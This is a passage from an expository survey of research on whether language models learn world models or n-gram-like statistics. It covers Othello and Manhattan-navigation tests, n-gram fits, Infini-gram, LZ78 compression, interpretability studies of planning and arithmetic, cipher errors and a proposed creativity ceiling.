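A network can use an internal map to choose its next step even if the map is wrong in many places. Checking whether each predicted step is legal may miss these errors, because many states allow the same next step. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two stricter tests for sources that a finite automaton can describe. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, its predictions should reflect which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

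In the even process, for example, 0 and 011 both lead to state A, so exactly the same strings can follow them. But 01 leads to a different state, because the next symbol can be 0 after 0 but not after 01. A model is therefore wrong if it treats 0 and 011 differently or treats 0 and 01 alike.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always produced legal turns and usually found valid routes between places that had not been paired in training. Probes could also recover the current intersection with high accuracy. But the networks did poorly on the two tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the networks' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over other streets. Because of these errors, the networks often failed to reach the destination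 after a forced detour.

The outcome depended heavily on the training data. Networks trained on random walks through the city recovered a better map than those trained on the shortest routes, which omit many unusual turns. An Othello network trained on random games did well on the tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. The two Othello networks had the same architecture, so the architecture can't explain why only one had a coherent representation of the board.

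In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied what a trained network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. In Othello, networks retrained to output the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board tended to have the same legal moves as the right one. This suggests that the networks had grouped boards partly by their legal next moves.

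That finding is in some tension with the experiment by Shai and colleagues, where the network separated states with identical next-symbol probabilities. But their source had only 36 belief states, and a network with limited capacity is more likely to drop distinctions when there are far more positions to tell apart. The tests also differ, because a probe can recover a distinction from anywhere in the activations, while retraining on a new task favours whatever the network already relies on most.

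Othello-GPT has a fixed context window, so it is a Markov chain whether its internal model of the board is perfect, patchy or absent. A coherent board model rules out a table of counts as the explanation for its predictions, but a patchy one leaves room for something between the two, such as many overlapping rules that are each right most of the time.

### From artificial sources to text

Language has no agreed list of hidden states to check a model against. In Othello, the researchers knew to look for the board. In a novel, the next word depends on the grammar of the sentence, the plot, the speaker's mood and the author's habits, and nobody can calculate the ideal belief about all of them. A probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable, as with black and white discs, or succeed because it detected some other feature of the text that correlates with the variable.

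Artificial data can also cover the possibilities more fully than text does. Random Othello games include strange positions as readily as common ones, and a program can generate as many games as a network needs. In championship games, people choose their moves for a purpose and leave most possibilities untried. Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal 5.17 percent of the time after training on championship games, about 500 times as often as after training on random ones. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of purposeful play from the effect of having far fewer games, about 140,000 in all. Text has both limitations, since people write for a purpose and the supply of text is limited.

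The toy sources are also small. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more numbers than a model's activations contain, so a language model could hold only a compressed version. The experiments can't show which distinctions it would keep.

Dai and colleagues compared 12 open language models with several known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov sources. The models' predictions generally approached the ideal as the prompt grew. No single method matched them on every source and at every prompt length, so a method that fits one source cannot be assumed to fit another. Predictors based on the last few symbols and a method that updates an internal state after each symbol both came close in some cases. The researchers could rule out Baum–Welch as a match because it predicts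 well from much shorter prompts than the language models need.

Two recent studies have tried to narrow the gap between simple artificial sources and natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers steered a language model's activations while it wrote ordinary text, switching the steering direction according to a Markov chain they had chosen. The resulting text looked natural but contained a hidden variable with known rules. Transformers trained on it learned belief states for that variable, but these were not the dominant pattern in their activations, and someone who didn't already know what to look for could easily have missed them.

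Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, without planting any structure in it, and found 13 groups of features whose activations were arranged as belief states would be, as points in a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Because features can form that shape by chance, Levinson also checked whether a point's position in the shape helped predict the text better than any single feature did. Only a few of the 13 groups passed a version of this check, and Levinson describes them as preliminary evidence.

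## How far n-gram statistics predict the output of trained language models

Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for ordinary text, but researchers can count the n-grams in a model's training text and compare the model's predictions with those the counts give. These predictions agree often enough to take the n-gram view seriously. But the most striking figures come from choosing the n-gram rule after seeing the model's answer, or from models that have barely begun training.

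### Rules chosen after the fact

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The study then tried to match each of its predictions with a rule based on up to seven of the latest tokens. A rule can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For the context "the tired dog", three of the possible rules are:

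| Rule | Pattern to match in the training stories |
|---|---|
| Keep, keep, keep | "the tired dog" |
| Keep, drop, keep | "the dog" |
| Keep, wildcard, keep | "the", any one token, "dog" |

Each rule gives the proportion of times each token came right after the rule's pattern in the training stories. The wildcard rule pools "the tired dog" with "the brown dog" and "the furry dog", which helps when the exact phrase is rare.

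With seven tokens of context, there are several hundred rules. For every token in 100 unseen stories, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether both had the same top prediction. The top predictions matched in 78 percent of cases, or 79 percent with another measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, they matched in 68 percent. For comparison, the TinyStories model's top prediction was the actual next token in 69.6 percent of cases.

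Nguyen calls these matches descriptive and not explanatory, because finding the best rule requires the model's answer. Every extra rule is also an extra chance to match. The same experiment gives an idea of how much this matters:

| How the rule is chosen | Same top prediction |
|---|---|
| In advance: the longest recent context that occurs in the training text | 56.7% |
| Afterwards, from rules that keep the latest 0 to 7 tokens | 65.6% |
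| Afterwards, from rules that can also drop tokens | 71.1% |
| Afterwards, from rules that can also use wildcards | 78.0% |

The first two rows use the same counts and differ only in how the context length is chosen, so choosing it in hindsight adds about 9 points. The rest of the increase comes partly from better rules and partly from more chances to match, and we can't separate the two from these figures. The 56.7 percent is the best estimate here of how often a count table would have predicted the model's choice in advance. More refined n-gram models might do better, but Nguyen left them out for simplicity.

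In one story, the model predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the next word in the text is "climb". The closest rule, which matched a full stop, any token and then "loved to", also predicted "play". Soon afterwards the text has "She climbed". After "She", the model predicted "would", while the closest rule, which matched "loved to climb", any token and "She", correctly predicted "climb". The method doesn't determine beforehand which pattern to use at each point. A program that wrote stories with these rules would have to choose among them without being given the answer, and making that choice may be much of what a transformer does.

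Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. Where the five gave nearly the same prediction, one of the simple keep-only rules usually came close to it, even when the context was rare in the training text. There are so few of these rules that luck is unlikely to explain these matches.

Nguyen thinks current models go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. A similar account might work if the rules applied to categories of words instead of individual tokens, like the hidden word classes in Pereira's bigram model. Nobody has yet written such rules for a large model.

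### Three predictors and 1,418 checkpoints

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, left much less room for hindsight. They used a single formula for all the words a model was tested on:

$\log p_{\text{model}} \approx a + b_1 \log p_1 + b_2 \log p_5 + b_3 s$

Here $p_1$ is the word's overall frequency, $p_5$ is its 5-gram probability given the preceding four words, and $s$ measures how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it, according to a separate set of embeddings. A regression finds the single set of values for $a$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ that best fits about 78,000 words, each from a different sentence that was not in the models' training text. The fit was almost the same on another 39,000 words not used in the regression.

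The researchers repeated this for 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula explained at most 86 to 98 percent of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model. Each model reached its peak early in training, when its predictions depended most on word frequency and so were easy to describe with simple word statistics.

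After the peak, the fit fell sharply. It then levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters, while the largest models declined most in the last phase of training. Even there, the formula explained at least half of the variance. During the same phase, the larger models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, which suggests that their predictions had come to depend on something the three predictors don't capture.

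The models also learned n-grams in a consistent order. Their predictions first correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies, then with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. Nguyen's transformer similarly moved away from rules with up to four tokens of context while still getting closer to those with six or seven. Edelman and colleagues had seen comparable stages in networks trained on random Markov chains. A language model therefore seems to resemble a small count table early in training, and to resemble it less closely later.

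Models without attention follow this course too. Michaelov and colleagues trained three designs on the same text in the same order: a transformer and two models that carry a state from token to token instead of using attention, the recurrent network RWKV and Mamba. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. This similarity counts against the view that attention by itself makes a transformer special. However, the models had fewer than 170 million parameters and a short training run, so the designs may diverge later.

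It is also unclear how much a correlation with n-grams reveals about a model's method. Any good predictor of English, including a person who understood every sentence, will give "York" a high probability after "New" and will usually rate "of" as more likely than "osprey". The correlation shows that the model has learned facts about English that n-grams also capture, but a count table is only one way to learn them.

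### The words that matter

A formula can explain most of the variance in word probabilities and still be badly wrong about the words that determine whether an answer is correct. Common words are many thousands of times more frequent than rare ones, so much of the variance comes from the difference between words like "of" and words like "osprey". A formula that captures this difference scores well even if it often fails to predict which of two equally common nouns is right.

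Suppose the model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 bits, where each bit is a factor of two in probability. The formula's typical error is then $5\sqrt{1-R^2}$ bits, where $R^2$ is the share of variance it explains. If $R^2$ is 98 percent, the error is 0.7 bits, or a factor of 1.6. If $R^2$ is 50 percent, the error is 3.5 bits, or a factor of about 12, which is the difference between a probability of 5 percent and one of 60 percent.

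The errors can also be concentrated in a few places. A formula that matched the model exactly on 999 words and was off by a factor of 1,000 on the last one would still explain about 99.6 percent of the variance, even if the words were a worked solution to an arithmetic problem and the last one was the answer.

Agreement on the top prediction has the same weakness, because it weights every token equally. Many tokens only finish a word or a set phrase, and a count table can predict those correctly without any information about the text's topic.

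### A table with no length limit

Rules with five or seven tokens may be too short to test the n-gram view fairly. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *Infini-gram*. For each prediction, their program finds the longest run of tokens ending the text so far that also occurs in its corpus, and uses the proportions of tokens that came next there. This rule is fixed in advance. For their main accuracy test, they used a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test text.

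The program gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model built from the same corpus. When at least 15 preceding tokens had a match in the corpus, it did so in more than 75 percent of cases. It was good at completing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name.

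This is impressive for a program that only looks up matching passages in a corpus, but the program isn't a usable language model. For more than half of the tokens, the matching passages had only one continuation, so the program gave that continuation a probability of 1 and every other token 0. It was wrong in a quarter of those cases, so it gave the actual next token a probability of zero at least one time in eight, which makes its perplexity infinite.

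Instead of comparing the table directly with neural models, Liu and colleagues mixed the two sets of probabilities and measured how much the table helped. The models date from 2023 or earlier:

| Neural model | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 14.42 | 9.93 |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 5.30 | 4.41 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.59 | 3.96 |

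The two Llama-2 rows use a larger n-gram table, built from 1.8 trillion tokens. With this table, the 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 70-billion-parameter model alone. When the Llama-2 models gave the actual next token a very low probability, the table still predicted it correctly more than 20 percent of the time.

These gains came from the network and the table making different mistakes, and they are evidence against the idea that a neural model already contains such a table. The researchers built GPT-J's table from the same corpus GPT-J was trained on, so if the network had worked by looking up what followed each passage, adding the table should have made little difference.

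The gains didn't carry over to generating text. In preliminary experiments, the table sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the combined model digress. A mixture can have lower perplexity and still write worse. Suppose the table has a weight of 10 percent and puts all its probability on one token. If that token is right and the neural model gave it a probability of 1 percent, the combined probability rises to 10.9 percent, a gain of 3.4 bits. If it is wrong, the right token loses only a tenth of its probability, a loss of 0.15 bits. The average improves, but in the second case a program generating text will pick the wrong token one time in ten, and that token becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

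Liu and colleagues also had neural models continue human-written documents, and found that overall the table predicted the machine text about as well as human text. Always choosing the most probable token produced longer matches with the corpus than human writing does, while sampling from the more probable tokens produced matches about as long as those in human writing. A high rate of agreement with n-grams therefore doesn't show that a writer is only a count table, because the people who wrote the test documents had a similar rate.

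### Rare word pairs in recent models

None of these studies covered models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examined nine models at or near the frontier, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5, and five smaller ones. They counted the pairs of adjacent words that never occurred in a reference corpus and measured how improbable the text was under a trigram model.

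On the same essay assignments, all nine of the stronger models used more rare n-grams than students did. An example of such unusual wording, from one of Claude Opus 5's coding sessions, is "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". The researchers also used another program to translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back. The paraphrases had fewer unseen word pairs, so much the same content could be expressed in more ordinary wording.

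Neither comparison is perfect. The students were in grades 6 to 12, so their simpler vocabulary may explain some of the gap. Machine translation favours common phrasing, so it would probably make human writing more ordinary too. The differences between models are more informative. Translation made little or no difference to the n-gram measures for the two small Llama models and for Olmo's base model, which has had only pre-training. Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger for the model trained to follow instructions than for the base model, and largest for the model trained to reason.

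Clark and colleagues think the likely reason is that training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers in few tokens, whether or not people find them easy to read. To test this, they trained a small model to describe events in single sentences and penalised it for every token. It became more likely to write "the book the professor wrote" than "the book that the professor wrote", and it also dropped "that" from constructions that were not in the training exercises. The effect on unrelated constructions was weaker. Only one of four shifted toward the shorter form, and only in some training set-ups. The trend is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on nearly all the features that make text hard to read.

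The reference corpus was much smaller than the models' training text, so some of the "unseen" pairs may have occurred in the training text. Still, if further training makes models favour rarer phrasing, counts from the pre-training text probably predict the output of today's models less well than that of the models Nguyen and Michaelov studied.

### The Lempel-Ziv test

These comparisons don't show how well a much simpler method could do with a language model's resources. Shalizi has proposed a Lempel-Ziv chatbot that would test this. He describes a version of the compressor called LZ78, which divides a text into phrases, each the shortest sequence not yet in its dictionary. For example, it divides "abababa" into a, b, ab and aba. Each new phrase is either a single new symbol or an old phrase plus one symbol, so the phrases get longer as patterns recur.

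Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, set out how to turn these phrases into predictions. The program counts which symbols have followed the same beginning of a phrase, and adds a small constant to each count. If the constant is 1, the four phrases above give these probabilities:

- Three of the four phrases start with a, so the next phrase starts with a with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3.
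- Two phrases continued after an initial a, both times with b, so b follows an initial a with probability (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4.

This predictor is a count table with add-one smoothing, and its contexts grow longer as it processes more text. Sagan and Weissman proved that, on an endless sequence, it does at least as well as any finite-state predictor. A language model with fixed weights and a fixed window is a finite-state predictor, so Shalizi's expectation that the two would have similar perplexity is sound in the limit.

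Shalizi acknowledges that real corpora may be nowhere near that limit. The main difficulty is that LZ78 begins every phrase with an empty context. If English carries one to two bits of information per character, the phrases in a trillion characters of text would average only about 18 to 35 characters, even if the method already worked as well as it does in the limit. A chatbot built this way would discard the user's question every few words. He also wants to test methods such as probabilistic suffix trees, which don't discard their context like this and would be stronger competitors.

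Nobody appears to have run the test at full scale. The nearest attempt Shalizi knew of, Delétang and colleagues' *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), used ordinary gzip. According to Sagan and Weissman, gzip did better than language models at generating audio but worse at generating text. Sagan and Weissman built a text generator from LZ78 but didn't compare it with neural networks. In 2026 the programmer nathanrs released *gzipt*, a small tool that uses gzip to continue a prompt. Its sample of imitation Shakespeare includes the line "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel" and soon starts repeating itself. But gzip can use only the previous 32 kilobytes of text, so its failures are weak evidence about how a compressor with a language model's memory would perform.

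Infini-gram had more memory than Shalizi's test would allow, though it isn't a compressor. Its index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 2.5 terabytes for the 360-billion-token corpus, which is about 18 times the size of Llama-2 70B's weights at two bytes per weight. Even with that much storage, exact-match lookup produced irrelevant tokens that a neural model had to compensate for.

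## Evidence from inside large models and from their errors

Researchers can study how a large model reaches its output by examining its internal steps between prompt and answer. They can also study its wrong answers, since methods that give the same answers on easy cases often fail on different cases.

### Tracing a single answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at particular words. They considered single neurons hard to interpret because they usually respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme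 with "it".

For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph describes an imperfect imitation of the original model and takes the original's attention weights as given, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed features inside the original and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

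One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The graph contained the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". As in the Othello experiment, a table would still have answered "Austin", because the prompt hadn't changed. But the graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut as well.

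Addition gave a similar mixture. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. The second group is a lookup table for single digits, but the model also uses it outside written sums, so a stored table can be one part of a general procedure. For example, the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model predicted 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

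### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

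These features affected the whole line. The "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and 70 percent of the new lines ended in the chosen word. For example, in a poem about rain, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

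### One token at a time

A model that outputs one token at a time can still compute more than that token at each step. Someone dictating a letter also says one word at a time, even when the whole letter is already written.

Looking ahead can be necessary even to predict the next token. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs information about the word after it. In symbols, if $c$ is the text so far,

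$P(\text{an} \mid c) = \sum_w P(\text{an}, w \mid c)$

where the sum covers every word $w$ that could come after "an". If "astronomer" is by far the most likely answer, it accounts for most of the total.

Training can also reward computation that only becomes useful later. The penalty at each position depends on the next token alone, but attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. So when training adjusts the weights to improve the prediction of "rabbit", it can change what the network computes at the line break several words earlier.

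All of this is consistent with the proof that a language model is a Markov chain, because the network computes its "rabbit" features from tokens in the context window.

### Planning in other models

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. Their cases are good evidence that these mechanisms exist in one model, but not that they are typical.

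Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They argue that decoding a future word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model has a plan. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, yet a probe could probably predict several of its next numbers. They define a planning model as one with an internal representation that causes it both to produce a particular later word and to prepare for that word in the preceding text.

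By this standard, the study found planning over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases where it was correct. Suppressing features for the planned word made the correct article less likely in these cases, and strengthening them corrected many of the models' mistakes.

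Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, up to about 40 percent of the larger models' second lines ended in the new rhyme. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words had. The models seemed to begin the second line with little planning and, near its end, use attention to retrieve the rhyme from the first line.

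Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes and added it at the end of the first line. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. The change also affected words before the rhyme, in one case turning "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had already made that rhyme more likely.

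The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward but usually mattered only towards the end of the line. In some couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that prepared for short phrases such as "in the night". A model that planned only a few words ahead could produce both results without choosing its rhyme before starting the line.

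It also matters where researchers make the change. In most of Maar's models, it worked well only at the last word of the first line. A model without a plan would respond to this too, if it looked back at that word whenever it needed a rhyme. The line break is a better place to test for a plan, because it has no sound of its own. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced a model's activations there with those from a poem that had a different rhyme, then counted how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme:

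| Model | Study | Lines with the other poem's rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Ma and Rui | 63% at the most effective layer |
| Qwen3-32B | Ma and Rui | close to 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Ma and Rui | close to 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Jacopin | 0.9%, compared with 0.3% without the change |

Ma and Rui could also decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the large Qwen and Llama models, but changing the activations there had almost no effect. The models relied instead on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads copied the rhyme from that word to the line break, and later layers used the copy. The 63 percent comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval from 48 to 78 percent.

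Jacopin's small models responded strongly to changes at the line break, but only in the next word. When Jacopin added a feature for a rhyming word there, one model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases but still didn't end the line with the new rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model.

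The results of these experiments also depend on choices that papers often don't report. When Jacopin replaced one injected feature with another in one model, the largest increase in the target word's probability went from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even then, the probability was below 1 percent.

All of these models are transformers, so having attention and many layers isn't enough to make a model plan a rhyme at the line break. Size isn't enough either, since Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B. Something else in a model's design or training must make the difference.

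### Errors on a fixed rule

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "come" becomes "pbzr" and "code" becomes "pbqr". Anyone who applies the rule correctly can decode a message without considering how likely it is. But language models are trained mainly to predict likely text, and *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that this would affect their accuracy even on such tasks.

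In one test, GPT-4 had to decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. It decoded 51 percent correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when the answer was an unlikely sequence of words, even though the encoded texts were about equally improbable in both cases. Many of the errors replaced an unlikely answer with a likelier one. For example, GPT-4 decoded the encoded form of "escalation of functions" as "escalation of conflicts".

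Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 scored 82 percent with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but 2 percent with a shift of 2, which is much rarer in web text. Similarly, it was right 33 percent of the time when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

In these cipher results, GPT-4 seems to have used the encoded letters unreliably and filled the gaps with likely text. A program that shifted letters correctly would do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, which GPT-4 did not. A table of stored answers would have no entry for a jumbled sentence that nobody had encoded before, yet GPT-4 decoded some of those.

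In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

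The effect of task frequency was smaller. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*, the model was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On acronyms, it was almost perfect whether it had to use the first or the second letter of each word, but the second-letter version took far more reasoning tokens.

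Both models are old, so these percentages don't show how accurate current systems are. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses the cipher to measure models' preferences directly. It describes giving Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings and having them choose among the 26 possible shifts, including no shift. The strings hide no message, so every shift is equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model. This method can reveal a bias that an accuracy test would miss.

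### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Models can also state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time, but often failed to recognise examples, produce new ones or edit existing ones to fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the word, GPT-4o correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

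Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of apparent understanding "potemkin". They argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good questions expose most of them. Someone who can explain ABAB can usually recognise it too. If models fail in ways that people don't, the same exam is much weaker evidence that they understand.

The addition example suggests how such a gap could arise. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but its features had computed the sum differently. The researchers suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model could likewise learn to state a definition separately from learning to apply it.

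Given such failures, a model's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that it can use the concept. The failures don't show that the model has no internal representation of the concept. GPT-4o judged the rhyme correctly once the word was written, so the failure may have been in finding a suitable word.

### Grading the mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose grading such findings by what a mechanism connects:

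- **Conceptual understanding** requires a feature that brings together many descriptions of the same thing.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** requires connections between features that represent facts, and the ability to keep track as the facts change.
- **Principled understanding** requires a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts with the rule behind them.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is a feature in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. They also require a feature to cause the model's behaviour and help explain its success, because a sceptic could reply that any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world. When researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it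 answered that it was the bridge.

The "Texas" features meet the causal requirement because replacing them changed the answer in the expected way. The link from Dallas to Texas belongs in the second grade of understanding, as does Othello-GPT's internal board. GPT-4's cipher results are evidence against principled understanding of shift ciphers, because one compact rule would handle a shift of 2 as well as it handles shifts of 1 and 3.

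For the third grade, Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and, after much more training, suddenly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced memorised answers with something more general. The best-known cases come from small networks trained on a single task. They show that training can produce a general circuit, but they don't show how often large language models contain one.

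The grades describe how a model organises information, and philosophers can still disagree about whether that organisation amounts to understanding. The grades are more useful than a single verdict on a whole model because researchers can give different answers for different tasks.

### Shortcuts alongside rules

Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms operating on almost every prompt they examined. For the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays, two paths raised the score of "basketball". One led from features for Jordan to "basketball", and the other led from the word "sport" to sports in general.

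A transformer can easily combine shortcuts with more general methods. Each layer adds its results to the list of numbers at each position, so many separate computations can contribute to the same final score. Training reinforces whatever lowers the average penalty, and a shortcut that is usually right can lower it even when the model also has a more general method.

A small example shows how this could produce errors like those on the ciphers. Suppose a model chooses between two words at each step. Its decoding rule adds 3 to the score of the correct word, and its bias toward likely text adds 2 to the score of the likelier word. If the correct word is also the likelier one, the scores are 5 and 0, and the softmax gives the correct word a probability of 99.3 percent. If the other word is likelier, the scores are 3 and 2, and the correct word gets 73 percent. The chance of decoding a whole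 ten-word sentence correctly is about 94 percent if every correct word is the likelier one and 4 percent if none is, although the rule adds 3 to the correct word's score in both cases.

Prompts whose correct answer is a likely word are a poor test of whether a model has a rule, because the rule and the shortcut lead to the same word. When the correct answer is unlikely, they lead to different words, but a wrong answer shows only that the model followed the shortcut, and it may still have the rule. Changing a feature inside the model can reveal a rule even on a prompt where the shortcut would have been enough.

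## Whether the architecture limits creativity: derived limits and measured novelty

Psychologists usually count a product as creative if it is both new and good for its purpose, which rules out both a random string of letters and a perfect copy of *Hamlet*. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity connects familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear?", with the answer "Sneakers". Exploratory creativity finds new things that an existing set of rules allows, such as a logic puzzle or a further consequence of a physical theory. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as when a physicist replaces a theory. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the first two kinds into tests for language models.

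David Cropley and Vishal Misra both argue that language models have a built-in limit on creativity. Cropley's limit would apply to all three kinds of creativity, while Misra's applies only to the transformational kind.

### A ceiling of one quarter

Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, multiplies effectiveness by novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. As Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the argument, "mat" is an effective way to complete "The cat sat on the" because it is probable, but for the same reason it is the least novel choice. "Growling cloud" would be novel but make no sense. If a word's effectiveness is its probability $p$ and its novelty is $1-p$, its creativity is

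$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{4} - \left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is one half. Cropley matches 0.25 to the boundary between amateur and professional creativity on a scale psychologists use for people. He concludes that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but a language model never will.

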